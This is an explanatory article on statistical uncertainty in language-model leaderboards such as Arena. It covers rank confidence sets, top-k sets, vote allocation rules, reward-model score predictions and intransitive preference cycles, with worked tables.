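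A computer simulation can determine how much to widen the intervals. It repeatedly draws random errors for all the scores, using their estimated variances and covariances, and records the largest error in any gap, measured in standard errors. The value that this largest error exceeds in only 5% of draws sets the width of the intervals. For ten models with equally precise, independent scores, the intervals for one model's nine gaps extend about 2.7 standard errors each way, compared with 1.96 for a single gap.

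The nine-gap version gives a marginal set, whose 95% guarantee applies to one model's rank. A simultaneous set covers the ranks of all the models at once. For ten models it must account for 45 gaps, so the intervals extend about 3.2 standard errors. A company deciding whether to use one particular model needs the marginal set, while a reader who wants to trust the whole list needs the simultaneous one.

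The four invented models have six pairwise gaps. This table uses the Bonferroni correction, which gives slightly wider intervals than the simulated correction but is easier to check.

| Pair | Gap in Elo points | Separate 95% interval | Corrected for six gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash and Birch | 120 | ± 42 | ± 56 |
| Ash and Cedar | 191 | ± 81 | ± 109 |
| Ash and Dogwood | 432 | ± 95 | ± 128 |
| Birch and Cedar | 70.4 | ± 69.5 | ± 94 |
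| Birch and Dogwood | 311 | ± 85 | ± 115 |
| Cedar and Dogwood | 241 | ± 49 | ± 66 |

After correction for multiple comparisons, Ash is first and Dogwood is last, but Birch and Cedar could each be second or third. Without the correction, the confidence interval for every gap excludes zero, which would suggest a definite order for all four models.

Mogstad and colleagues also compared their method with one by Klein and colleagues (2018), which uses joint intervals for the scores themselves. Klein's method is essentially Arena's counting rule with the missing correction added. In Mogstad's simulations, it generally produced much larger sets than the method based on gaps. The free software package *csranks* computes the gap-based sets from only the scores and their covariance matrix.

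*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) uses a rule from Gao and colleagues (2023) that is closer to Arena's. The rule compares an ordinary interval for the model being ranked with slightly wider intervals for its competitors, then counts the competitors' intervals that lie entirely above or below the model's.

Mogstad and colleagues show that bootstrapping the ranking fails when several competitors are equal or nearly equal. This method resamples the votes many times and reports the range of ranks that a model gets. Suppose 100 models are exactly tied for first. By the usual definition they all have rank 1, but chance will place most of them far down the estimated ranking, and their resampled ranks will tend to stay near those places. As the number of tied models grows, the chance that a model's range contains its true rank falls towards zero.

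### Rank sets for language models

In *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026) applied the gap-based method to ten models from Arena's dataset of about 140,000 votes, leaving out ties. They let each model's score vary with prompt type and computed marginal 95% sets for ten prompt types, such as code and mathematics.

Most of the order was unresolved. DeepSeek-R1 came first on problem-solving prompts, but eight of the ten models had sets of possible ranks that included first place. On code prompts, four models did. Across all ten prompt types, only two models had a single possible rank. Grok 4 was first on prompts tagged only as "specific", and Amazon Nova Pro was last on creativity prompts.

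Grok 4's result deserves some caution. The study reports 100 marginal 95% confidence sets, each of which may miss the true rank up to 5% of the time, so about five could be wrong. A set picked out because it is the most striking of the 100 may be more likely to miss than the 95% suggests.

Two papers from November 2026 extend the methods for constructing rank sets. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) constructs simultaneous rank sets for votes collected adaptively, meaning that earlier results influenced which comparisons came next. Xia and Gu (2026), in *Differentially Private Statistical Inference for Rankings from Pairwise Comparisons*, protect voters' privacy by adding random noise to the Bradley-Terry fit. Their method gives confidence sets for individual ranks and tests whether a model belongs in the top K. They use it to rank language models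 for creative writing.

### Who could be in the top k?

A buyer might want a shortlist of the three best models, in any order. Taking the three highest scores is risky if the fourth is only a point behind. A confidence set for the top k instead includes every model that we can't rule out of the top k based on the votes, so it usually has more than k members. It contains all of the true top k with 95% probability.

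Mogstad and colleagues illustrate this with five areas of the United States, ranked by how well children from poorer families do as adults.

| Area | Estimated mobility | Standard error | 95% set for the rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linton | 0.608 | 0.014 | 1 |
| Gordon | 0.443 | 0.010 | 2–4 |
| Trenton | 0.433 | 0.010 | 2–4 |
| Jordan | 0.413 | 0.050 | 2–5 |
| Albany | 0.331 | 0.002 | 4–5 |

Linton and Gordon have the two highest estimates, but the 95% set for the top two contains every area except Albany. It includes Trenton because Trenton's estimate is almost as high as Gordon's, and Jordan because Jordan's estimate is too imprecise to rule it out.

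The simple way to get this set is to compute simultaneous best ranks for all competitors and keep those whose best rank is k or better. Mogstad and colleagues also propose a more direct method, which tests only whether at least k others are better than a given competitor, regardless of which ones. This method gave smaller sets in their simulations, but it takes more computation.

Choosing by estimated rank alone can lead to poor decisions. In an experiment in Seattle and the surrounding county, researchers helped low-income families move to neighbourhoods whose estimated mobility was in the top third. Mogstad and colleagues found that these neighbourhoods were not statistically distinguishable from the others, so the families may not have moved anywhere better. Similarly, a company that pays more for a "top-three" model may not be getting a better one.

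### The claim to be number one

A model can be called number one only if the votes show that it is better than every other model, and a narrow interval around its own score isn't enough to show that.

If someone names the model in advance, this test needs no correction for the number of rivals. If the model is not the best, at least one rival is as good or better, and the claim can succeed only if the test against that rival goes wrong, which happens at most 5% of the time. Usually, though, people look at the leaderboard first and test whichever model is on top. With two equally good models, this doubles the chance of a false claim, because either could lead by chance. Using the two-sided 95% interval for the gap brings the chance back to 5%.

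Gemini 4 Argon passes this test on the October text leaderboard, if the errors in the scores are independent. Its hardest comparison is with Claude Opus 5.5, which it led by 18 ± 12 points. Argon also led the coding leaderboard that week, with 1,562 ± 17 points from 1,233 votes, but its lead over Claude Fable 5 there was 11 ± 18. Applying Arena's formula to the coding scores gives Argon a worst rank of 11th or lower, so its first place in coding is much less certain than its first place in text.

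By 18 November, Gemini 4 Carbon had taken the lead in text with 1,526 ± 10 points, against Argon's 1,522 ± 5. The gap of 4 ± 11 points doesn't show which was better.

LMArena describes every model whose rank spread includes 1 as a contender for first place. In November, one of these was Meta's Muse Wonder, with 1,511 ± 6 points and a spread of 1–8. It trailed Argon by 11 ± 8 points and Carbon by 15 ± 12, again assuming independent errors. Someone who had planned to compare it only with Argon could rule it out as number one, but might not be able to with a method that accounts for hundreds of possible rivals.

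The leader's score is also likely to be too high, because the model in first place has often been lucky. If ten equally strong models each had an independent interval of ±9 points, the highest of the ten scores would be about 7 points too high on average. New votes tend to correct this, but they can also put another lucky model on top. Two equally good models may therefore each spend some weeks in first place, and both developers could truthfully say their model had topped the leaderboard.

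## Which pairs of models should voters be shown?

More votes make scores and ranks more certain, but votes on unevenly matched models add little because the results are predictable. The number of votes a ranking needs therefore depends on which pairs voters see.

### What one vote is worth

Each vote on a pair with win probability p adds p × (1 − p) to the Fisher information about the gap between the two models' scores. The table shows how many votes it takes to measure that gap to within 20 Elo points with 95% confidence, based on the earlier variance formula.

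| Stronger model's win probability | Gap in Elo points | Information per vote | Votes needed for ±20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 1,160 |
| 75% | 191 | 0.19 | 1,550 |
| 90% | 382 | 0.09 | 3,220 |
| 99% | 798 | 0.01 | 29,300 |

Battles between unevenly matched models give a less precise estimate of the score gap, even though they give a more precise win rate. After 1,000 battles, the standard error of the win rate is 1.6 percentage points for an even pair and 0.9 for a pair in which one model wins 90% of the time. But a strong favourite's win probability barely depends on the exact size of its lead. Adding 10 points to the gap raises the win probability by 1.4 percentage points for the even pair and by only 0.5 for the 90% pair, so a small error in the 90% pair's win rate becomes a large error in the estimated gap.

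### Why distant models still have to meet

An arena that showed only pairs of models with similar ratings would measure the gaps between neighbours well, but the gaps between models far apart in the ranking badly. Suppose eleven models are spaced 40 points apart, so the top model is 400 points above the bottom one, and the arena can collect 1,000 votes.

| How the arena spends its votes | Interval for a gap between neighbours | Interval for the gap from top to bottom |
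|---|---|---|
| 100 on each of the ten neighbouring pairs | ±69 | ±217 |
| 90 on each neighbouring pair, 100 on top against bottom | ±69 | ±105 |
| All 1,000 on top against bottom | Undefined | ±37 |

A vote between the top and bottom models carries only a third as much information as a vote between neighbours in the ranking. But without such votes, the gap between top and bottom has to be estimated by adding up ten estimated gaps between neighbours, and their errors accumulate. Moving a tenth of the votes to direct comparisons of the top and bottom models halves the interval for that gap and barely widens the intervals for the gaps between neighbours. These comparisons also keep the comparison graph connected, and researchers can use them to test whether odds multiply along the chain, as Bradley-Terry assumes.

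### The rule in the 2024 Arena paper

Chiang and colleagues proposed choosing pairs according to how much one more vote would narrow their intervals:

chance of showing pair a ∝ √(Vₐ/nₐ) − √(Vₐ/(nₐ + 1))

Here nₐ is the number of votes on the pair so far, and Vₐ estimates how much those votes vary. The first term measures the pair's current uncertainty, and the second measures its uncertainty after another vote. The intervals are for the entries of the win matrix, so the rule treats each pair separately.

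The table shows the rule applied to four pairs, with p × (1 − p) as the variance. The last column gives each pair's chance of selection relative to the first pair's.

| Stronger model's win probability | Votes so far | Relative chance of selection |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 100 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 25 | 7.8 |
| 90% | 25 | 4.7 |

The rule favors close pairs, but it favors pairs with few votes much more strongly. A pair that one model wins 90% of the time is nearly five times as likely to be shown if it has 25 votes as an even pair with 100. If the rule ran for a long time with these variances, even pairs would end up with only about 23% more votes than 90% pairs. The paper's own variance estimate weights each vote by the inverse of the probability of showing its pair, which makes the rule favor rarely shown pairs even more.

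To test the rule, Chiang and colleagues fitted Bradley-Terry scores to 213,576 real votes, then simulated new votes from those scores. They counted how many votes each method needed to narrow the intervals to a given width.

| What they estimated | Precision | Votes with random selection | Votes with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win matrix | 0.2 | 6,800 | 4,400 |
| Scores, in log-odds | 0.3 (about 52 Elo points) | 17,200 | 16,400 |

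Random selection needed 54% more votes than the rule to estimate the win matrix, but only 5% more to estimate the scores. One reason is that there are far fewer scores than matrix entries. Fifty models form 1,225 pairs, and each entry in the win matrix depends only on its own pair's votes. Random selection leaves some pairs with very few votes by chance, and the rule corrects this. But fifty models have only 49 independent score gaps, and every battle a model is in helps to estimate its score, whoever the opponent is. Random selection already gives each model about the same number of battles, so the rule has little to correct.

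Avoiding lopsided pairs doesn't save many votes either, unless the pairs are very lopsided. A battle between models 150 points apart provides 83% as much information as an even one. A leaderboard that publishes only scores therefore gains little from this rule, if the simulation is a good guide. The simulation generated its votes from the Bradley-Terry model, so it doesn't test the rule on preferences that Bradley-Terry fits badly.

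### Choosing pairs for the scores, or for the winner

Optimal experimental design offers rules that aim at the scores directly. One common criterion, D-optimality, shrinks the joint confidence region for all the scores as fast as possible. For Bradley-Terry, this means showing the pair with the largest value of:

p × (1 − p) × variance of the gap between the two scores

A pair is worth showing if its result is hard to predict and its gap is still uncertain. The variance takes account of all the votes, including those on other pairs. For the four models in the invented table, the calculation gives:

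| Pair | p × (1 − p) | Variance of the gap | Product × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash and Birch | 0.222 | 0.015 | 3.3 |
| Ash and Cedar | 0.188 | 0.057 | 10.6 |
| Ash and Dogwood | 0.071 | 0.078 | 5.5 |
| Birch and Cedar | 0.240 | 0.042 | 10.0 |
| Birch and Dogwood | 0.122 | 0.063 | 7.7 |
| Cedar and Dogwood | 0.160 | 0.021 | 3.3 |

The best next battle is Ash against Cedar, which have never met. This pair ranks slightly ahead of Birch against Cedar, the closest pair. The gap between Ash and Dogwood is the most uncertain, but Ash should win 92% of their battles, so each would add little information. This approach relies on the model being fitted, so if the early scores are badly wrong, the values of p will be too, and the arena will collect votes on the wrong pairs.

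Dueling bandit algorithms suit someone who mainly wants to find the best model. They repeatedly pick two options and observe only which one wins. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits, where a gambler looks for the best machine but has to pay to try each one. Chiang and colleagues cite a 2015 paper by Szörényi and colleagues that uses this approach to find a ranking or a top option. That paper uses the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to choices among more than two options.

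A company choosing among 30 models would start with 435 possible pairs. Once the votes had ruled out 25 models, it could collect its remaining votes on the ten pairs formed by the other five. Many bandit algorithms also penalize each showing of a weak option, which makes sense on a site whose visitors want good answers. But a public leaderboard is meant to rank all the models, and those ruled out early would keep very imprecise scores.

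### How uneven selection changes the scores

If the Bradley-Terry formula were exactly right, showing some pairs more often than others would affect only the precision of the scores, because a single set of scores would fit every pair's true win rate. Otherwise, the fit gives more weight to the pairs with the most votes. This matters in the earlier example, where A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and A beats C 75% of the time, because no set of scores fits all three rates.

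Suppose an arena shows A against C in 1,000 battles and each of the other two pairs in 100. Inverse-probability weighting divides each vote's contribution to the log-likelihood by the probability of showing its pair. That probability is 10/12 for A and C and 1/12 for each of the other pairs, so a vote on A and C gets a weight of 1.2 and every other vote gets a weight of 12. Each pair then has a total weight of 1,200, as if the arena had shown all three pairs equally often.

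| Gap in Elo points | Unweighted fit | Weighted fit |
|---|---|---|
| A's lead over B | 94 ± 52 | 86 ± 54 |
| A's lead over C | 188 ± 24 | 172 ± 40 |

The weighting recovers the scores for an equal mix of pairs but adds variance. The interval for A's lead over C widens from ±24 to ±40, because the weighting gives the 1,000 battles between A and C no more influence than the 100 battles for each of the other pairs.

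With so few votes, the correction is hardly worthwhile, since it moves A's lead over B by only 8 points and the interval is over 50 points each way. With a hundred times as many votes, the interval would be about ±5 points, and the correction would matter. Even then, the weighted fit wouldn't be closer to the truth for every pair. A's 75% win rate against C corresponds to a lead of 191 points, and the unweighted fit comes closer to that.

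The reweighting that Arena introduced in July 2025 works on the same principle. It is meant to compensate for new models with few votes and retired models that can't collect any more. Arena warned that the wider intervals would produce more ties in the rankings, especially on leaderboards with few votes per model, such as the one for questions about images. Arena-Rank also includes the reweighting, which LMArena says is meant to treat models with fewer battles fairly.

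Pairs with no votes, like changing prompts, are a problem for LMArena's claim that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased. Voters can never compare two models if one was retired before the other arrived. In the Arena data up to September 2024, 58% of the possible pairs had no votes, so no set of weights could make the votes represent an equal mix of all pairs.

### Which models Arena actually shows

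Singh and colleagues found that Arena's practice looked quite different from the 2024 rule. They defined a model's sampling rate as the percentage of a day's battles in which it appears. For each provider, they recorded the highest daily rate that any of its models reached from January to March 2025. This was 34% for both Google and OpenAI, 22.0% for xAI and 17.9% for Meta, but only 3.3% for Reka.

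Singh and colleagues counted 38 public models that were still active that spring. If Arena had shown only those models, and equally often, each would have appeared in about 5% of battles. Models that appear more often also get more precise ratings. On a site with 10,000 battles a day, a model that appears in 34% of them would have an interval of about ±12 points after one day, compared with about ±37 for a model that appears in 3.3%. Developers whose models appear in more battles also get more data from users.

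These maximum rates probably exaggerate the usual differences. The researchers calculated them from about 5,800 battles they collected from the site over three months, an average of about 64 a day. On a day with 64 battles, 34% is 22 appearances and 3.3% is two. The maximum comes from the luckiest day, and a provider with many models has more chances of a lucky one. A high rate could also be legitimate for a few days after a launch, because a new model has few votes and any sensible rule would show it often. Still, chance alone is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

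Singh and colleagues thought Arena wasn't following the 2024 rule and asked it to return to it. Arena didn't dispute that it showed some models more often. It replied that it favours the best models, whichever company made them, to give users a better experience. It added that the biggest laboratories often have several of these models.

This is a reasonable aim for a site that depends on volunteers, but it differs from measuring every model well. Showing the leading models more often helps settle the order at the top, where scores are close and readers care most. It does little for a model in 200th place, whose score will stay imprecise even if its neighbours' scores are very close to it.

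Arena's stated policy has changed since then. In September 2025, LMArena said that a public model's chance of selection rose with its score and the width of its confidence interval. Arena's policy, last updated in April 2026, no longer has this rule. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, selection is now "typically uniform", with adjustments for leaderboard integrity and user experience. If the adjustments are small, this is close to the random selection in the 2024 simulation, which was nearly as efficient for estimating scores. The policy doesn't give the size of the adjustments, so outsiders can't work out the selection probabilities from it.

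### Scores before the votes arrive

Even with well-chosen pairs, collecting enough votes for a new model takes days. On 30 July 2026, Arena introduced AutoEval, which predicts a model's score on the day it launches. AutoEval uses a reward model, an AI system that takes a prompt and an answer and assigns the answer a number. Arena trained the reward model on millions of human votes so that answers people prefer tend to get higher numbers.

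AutoEval works in four steps:

1. It samples real prompts from the site, together with answers that other models gave.
2. The new model answers the same prompts.
3. The reward model rates both answers to each prompt, and a formula turns the difference between the ratings into a win probability. AutoEval uses this probability as a vote, so a 70% chance counts as 0.7 of a win.
4. The usual Arena ranking method combines these artificial votes with human votes on the other models.

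The softmax in the third step is the same logistic curve that Bradley-Terry uses, except that it compares two answers to one prompt. The process takes less than an hour. Arena labels the result "AutoEval" and updates it once enough people have voted.

To validate the method, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and predicted the scores of models released later. This is a fair test because the reward model couldn't have learned from votes on those models. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation above 0.98, and most predicted scores fell within the confidence intervals of the scores from human votes. In head-to-head comparisons among more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better model over 90% of the time when the true gap exceeded 10 points, and every time the gap exceeded 15.

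Those results are impressive, but the correlation overstates how close the task is to being solved. Models that differ by hundreds of points are easy to rank, and they raise the correlation. If Arena used the standard Spearman measure, a correlation of 0.98 among 40 models would still leave a typical model about two places from its correct position. The models in second to eighth place on the October text leaderboard were within 10 points of one another, and AutoEval is least reliable at gaps that small. Arena notes that its human votes can't separate models within 5 points of each other either. The "true" gaps in the test are estimated from those votes, so some of AutoEval's apparent errors may be errors in the human scores.

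AutoEval can also generate as many artificial votes as Arena will pay for, but these votes can't correct a bias in the reward model. If people start to prefer shorter answers, for example, a reward model trained on older votes will still consistently favour longer ones. Arena acknowledges that preferences change and that the reward model has to be updated to reflect them.

Arena suggests using AutoEval to shortlist promising models before a full human evaluation. AutoEval could also help choose pairs. Any rule that favors close battles needs an estimate of the new model's win probabilities, and before the first vote, AutoEval's predicted score would be the only basis for one. A prediction that was 15 points off would be good enough, since a battle between models 15 points apart is almost as informative as an even one.

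## What happens when preferences run in a circle?

If voters usually prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no ranked list can agree with all three results. Bradley-Terry still gives each model a score, and the resulting leaderboard doesn't show the conflict. The method can also go wrong in a milder case, where the votes put the models in a clear order but the gap between first and third doesn't equal the gap between first and second plus the gap between second and third.

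### Weak, moderate and strong transitivity

Suppose voters prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 75% of the time. Research on choice has three standard conditions for how often they should then prefer A to C. These conditions are called "stochastic" because they apply to probabilities, not to single choices. Bradley-Terry sets a stricter condition.

| Condition | Requirement for A against C | In this example |
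|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | At least 50% | 50% or more |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | At least the smaller of the two rates | 60% or more |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | At least the larger of the two rates | 75% or more |
| Bradley-Terry | The log-odds add up | Exactly 82% |

*Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) points out that the weak condition is ordinary transitivity of majority preferences. If there are no exact ties, then, only a cycle breaks it. The strong condition means a better model does at least as well as a worse one against every opponent. Each condition in the table implies the ones above it.

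Bradley-Terry is stricter than strong transitivity because it allows only one win rate for A against C, given the rates for the other two matchups. Rates of 76% and 99% would both satisfy strong transitivity, but under Bradley-Terry the odds of 3 to 2 and 3 to 1 multiply to 9 to 2, or 82%. This requirement, called additivity, means that log-odds must sum to the same total along every path of battles between two models, and to zero around every loop.

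Preferences can have a clear order and still break the strong condition. In the earlier example, B's misspelt copies of A's letters lose to the originals 90% of the time. Suppose voters also slightly prefer the style that A and B share to C's, so that A beats C 52% of the time and B beats C 51%. The order is A, B, C, and the moderate condition holds, but the strong condition would require A to beat C at least 90% of the time.

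*Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) describes a result by He and Natenzon that explains this pattern. Moderate transitivity holds exactly when the win probability depends on the score gap divided by a distance between the two options. A and B are almost the same letter, so the distance is tiny and a small difference in quality decides nearly every vote. C is further away, so a similar difference matters much less.

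*Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proves that strong transitivity allows accurate estimates of a large win matrix, but that the moderate and weak conditions don't allow meaningful estimates.

### Clear orders that come out wrong

*On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes a family of three-player games in which Elo can misrank the players even when every pair meets equally often. In one such game, A beats both B and C 55% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time. The correct order is A, B, C. But after 100 battles between each pair, A has 110 wins and B has 135, and a Bradley-Terry fit puts B 63 points ahead of A because B beats C so often.

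Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, proved that when all pairs meet equally often, the fitted scores rank the competitors by average win rate. That ranking is correct if strong transitivity holds.

Uneven battles remove this protection. Tang and colleagues give an example with five competitors, here called A to E, whose true order is alphabetical. Only four pairs ever meet: A and B, B and D, D and E, and C and E. With unlimited data, the scores would be:

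| Competitor | Score in Elo points | Results that determine it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 952 | Beats B 99% of the time |
| C | 799 | Beats E 99% of the time |
| B | 155 | Beats D 70% of the time |
| D | 7 | Beats E 51% of the time |
| E | 0 | Fixed as the anchor |

C finishes about 640 points above B, although B would win 60% of their battles. B would also beat E 99% of the time, but the two never meet, so the fit estimates B's strength from its modest record against D. In a simulation with 10,000 games, the intervals for B and C were far apart, so they did not reveal the error.

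Bertrand and colleagues argue that popular games are transitive but not additive. They analysed more than 4.7 million online chess games and 1.7 million games of StarCraft, a strategy video game. Among pairs of chess players who had met more than 80 times, the main pattern in the results was fully transitive. The main pattern in StarCraft was less transitive, even among pairs who had met more than 200 times.

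### Where cycles come from

One person's preferences can run in a circle when she weighs several attributes, as the psychologist Amos Tversky showed in 1969. Suppose a tenant compares three letters. Letter A has the best tone but three legal mistakes, B has a slightly worse tone and two mistakes, and C has the worst tone and one mistake. She ignores a difference of one mistake and goes by tone, so she prefers A to B and B to C. But A has two more mistakes than C, which is too many to ignore, so she prefers C to A.

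Her choices could also form a cycle if she picked whichever letter wins on most attributes. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) proves that a majority vote over three attributes can produce cycles of any length.

A group can have a cycle even if each member is perfectly consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century, and three voters are enough:

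| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose two of three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle. If three voters rank three options at random, the chance of a cycle is 1 in 18. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) uses this figure to show that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of options grows. With 30 options, the chance is at least 44%. Real voters don't rank at random, though. They largely agree when one model is much better than another, so cycles should be most common among models of similar quality.

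Differences between types of prompt can create a cycle, just as differences between voters do in Condorcet's example. Suppose a third of prompts ask for code, a third for letters and a third for mathematics. Everyone agrees that the models rank A, B, C on code, B, C, A on letters and C, A, B on mathematics. If voters choose the better model 80% of the time within each type, then A beats B in 60% of the pooled votes, B beats C in 60%, and C beats A in 60%.

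This cycle depends as much on the mix of prompts as on the models. If code grew to 60% of prompts and the other two types shrank to 20% each, A would beat both B and C, B would beat C, and the cycle would disappear.

Preferences can run in a circle even when all voters agree on what makes a good answer. Suppose A's answers are equally likely to be worth 2, 4 or 9 points, B's 1, 6 or 8, and C's 3, 5 or 7. All three models average 5 points, but A beats B in five of the nine possible combinations, B beats C in five, and C beats A in five.

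### What Bradley-Terry does with a cycle

Suppose each pair in the 60% cycle meets 100 times. Each model wins 60 battles against one opponent and 40 against the other, so it wins 100 of its 200 battles. Bradley-Terry therefore gives all three models the same score and predicts an even match for every pair. More votes would narrow the intervals but leave the scores tied, so someone choosing between A and B couldn't tell from the scores that voters prefer A.

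Now suppose A and B meet 1,000 times, while the other two pairs still meet 100 times each. The win rates haven't changed, but A's total is now 640 wins, B's is 460 and C's is 100. The best-fitting scores are about +30 Elo points for A, 0 for C and −30 for B.

| Pair | Actual result | Fitted prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | A wins 60% | A wins 59% |
| B against C | B wins 60% | B wins 46% |
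| C against A | C wins 60% | C wins 46% |

The fit nearly matches the result for A and B, the pair with the most votes, but reverses the voters' preference in the other two. It ranks the models A, C, B, although voters prefer B to C and C to A.

Any of the three models could come first in this way. If B and C met 1,000 times instead, B would lead with +30 points, and if C and A did, C would lead. Whoever sets how often each pair meets would therefore determine the winner, perhaps without knowing it. Weighting the pairs equally, as the previous section described, restores the three-way tie, but the ratings still don't show that the preferences form a cycle.

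### Counting triads

The oldest way to look for cycles is to count them. Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith developed this approach in 1940 for experiments in which every pair of items is compared. A triad is a set of three models, and it either contains a cycle or has one model that beats both of the others. This gives a shortcut for the count:

number of cyclic triads = number of triads − sum over all models of w × (w − 1)/2

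Here w is the number of opponents that a model beats by majority. Longer cycles don't have to be counted separately, because if every pair has a majority winner, any longer cycle implies that there is also a cyclic triad.

The number of cycles means little until we know how many chance would produce. Twenty models form 1,140 triads. If the models were all equally good and chance decided every majority, a quarter of the triads, or 285, would be cyclic on average. Chance can also produce cycles when the models differ slightly. Suppose three models are spaced 14 Elo points apart and fit Bradley-Terry exactly, so the true win rates are 52%, 52% and 54%. With 101 votes on each pair, the observed majorities would form a cycle about 18% of the time.

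One correction is to simulate votes from the fitted Bradley-Terry scores, with the same number of battles on each pair as in the real data. Repeating this many times shows how many cyclic triads to expect when there are no true cycles. The real data are evidence of true cycles only if they contain more cyclic triads than expected.

### Testing the fit

A goodness-of-fit test uses the size of each majority as well as its direction. It checks whether actual wins differ from predicted wins by more than chance would explain. For three models, the test has one degree of freedom, because Bradley-Terry fits three win rates with only two score gaps.

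| Strength of the cycle | Votes needed on each pair |
|---|---|
| 60% | 32 |
| 55% | 128 |
| 52% | 800 |

At these sample sizes, a result that matched the true rates exactly would just reach the usual 5% significance level, so an arena would need more votes to detect the cycle reliably. Weak cycles are easy to miss, and spreading votes over hundreds of models leaves few for any one triad. A triad can't be tested at all if two of its models have never been compared.

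A poor fit doesn't prove there is a cycle, either. With enough votes, the test would also reject Bradley-Terry for the earlier example with win rates of 60%, 60% and 75%, where the order is plainly A, B, C.

### Separating the ranking from the circle

*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) presents HodgeRank, which measures how much of the data a ranking can explain. The method treats each pairwise preference as a flow along a link of the comparison graph. It then uses least squares to find the scores whose differences best match these flows, and the flow that remains after subtracting those differences runs in circles.

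Here is the calculation for the 60%, 60% and 75% example, with the log-odds in Elo points and equal weight on each pair.

| Direction | Observed | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70 | 87 | −17 |
| B over C | 70 | 87 | −17 |
| C over A | −191 | −174 | −17 |

The observed values sum to −50 around the loop, within rounding error, whereas additivity requires a sum of zero. The method assigns a third of the −50 to each link as the cyclic part. The remainder is a consistent ranking, with gaps close to the Bradley-Terry gaps of 86 and 172 points.

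In this example, the cyclic part accounts for only 2% of the sum of the squared values. In the perfect 60% cycle, it accounts for the whole sum, because the ranking part is zero and each link has a cyclic flow of 70 points. A data set can therefore have a cyclic part without containing a cycle. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) calls the first property "cyclicality" and the second "intransitivity".

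Jiang and colleagues call the size of the leftover, cyclic part a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. This size needs the same correction for noise as a count of triads. With 100 votes on each pair, the cyclic part has a standard error of about 20 points, so the 17 points in the table could easily be noise.

HodgeRank also splits the cyclic part into local and global parts. The local part, or curl, comes from inconsistent triads. The global part, or harmonic flow, comes from longer loops whose inconsistency can't be traced to triads in the graph. Jiang and colleagues suggest that if the inconsistency is mostly local, we can trust the order of the 4th, 60th and 100th items but not of the 27th, 28th and 29th. They compare this to food lovers who can't agree on an order for hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza but nearly all rank caviar and truffles above them.

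This seems a useful guess, but it doesn't always hold. "Local" refers to triads in the graph, and a triad can join models that are far apart in the ranking. If voters have compared every pair of models, all of the cyclic part is local by definition, including any cycle among the models ranked 4th, 60th and 100th.

### What human votes show

There is little evidence on whether human votes about language models form cycles. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes the lack of a curated dataset of intransitive human preferences. Two studies of Arena votes provide some evidence.

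*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) reports cycles among 20 models in 33,000 Arena conversations, including one among models ranked between 12th and 20th. The conversations average about 174 per pair of models. With so few votes, chance would produce some cycles among closely matched models, so these cycles are weak evidence that voters' underlying preferences are cyclic.

In the larger study, Tang and colleagues tested Bradley-Terry on 1,493,621 Arena battles among 129 models. They split the battles randomly into two halves and, on one half, fitted a method that gives each model two numbers and can represent cycles. They then checked whether those numbers improved the Bradley-Terry fit to the other half. If Bradley-Terry were correct, any improvement would be due to chance, but they rejected that explanation (p = 0.001).

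An earlier version of the test, which used ordinary Bradley-Terry scores as the extra information, didn't reject Bradley-Terry on Arena's data. Trying two versions makes a false rejection more likely, but the later version's p-value of 0.001 is small enough to allow for that. Another test used each model's running Elo score and rejected Bradley-Terry far more strongly, with a p-value below one in ten billion. But running scores change over time, so that test may have picked up changes in prompts or voters. All of these results could occur without cycles if the gaps between models don't add up from one pair to the next.

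The misfit also makes almost no difference to predictions. Tang and colleagues used cross-entropy to measure how well several methods predicted each next vote. Lower cross-entropy is better, and guessing 50% every time scores 0.693.

| Method | Arena votes | Hearthstone games |
|---|---|---|
| Elo | 0.6607 | 0.6898 |
| Elo extended to allow cycles | 0.6611 | 0.6847 |
| Each pair's own past win rate | 0.6619 | 0.6853 |

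Allowing for cycles helped when ranking 27 types of deck in Hearthstone, a card game. It didn't help on Arena, although the average model there had more than 23,000 battles. Even the best fit in hindsight was hardly better with cycles than without them, so the result doesn't seem to come from having too little data, a common problem for complex methods. Any cycles in the Arena votes are therefore probably weak, or limited to pairs with a small share of the battles.

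These data can't show much about individual voters. To detect one person choosing in a circle, an arena would have to show her all three pairings of three models' answers to the same prompt, which ordinary battles don't do. A cycle in the pooled votes could come from one person's mixed criteria, disagreement between people or the mix of prompts, and the totals don't show which.

### What machine judges show

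Researchers can ask a language model to compare every pair of answers to the same question, so there is much more evidence about machine judges than about human voters. That evidence doesn't apply directly to human votes, which combine the tastes of many people.

*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested for cycles in three AI judges' verdicts on long answers to questions and found violations of transitivity in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. These large differences suggest that cycles depend on the judge as well as the answers.

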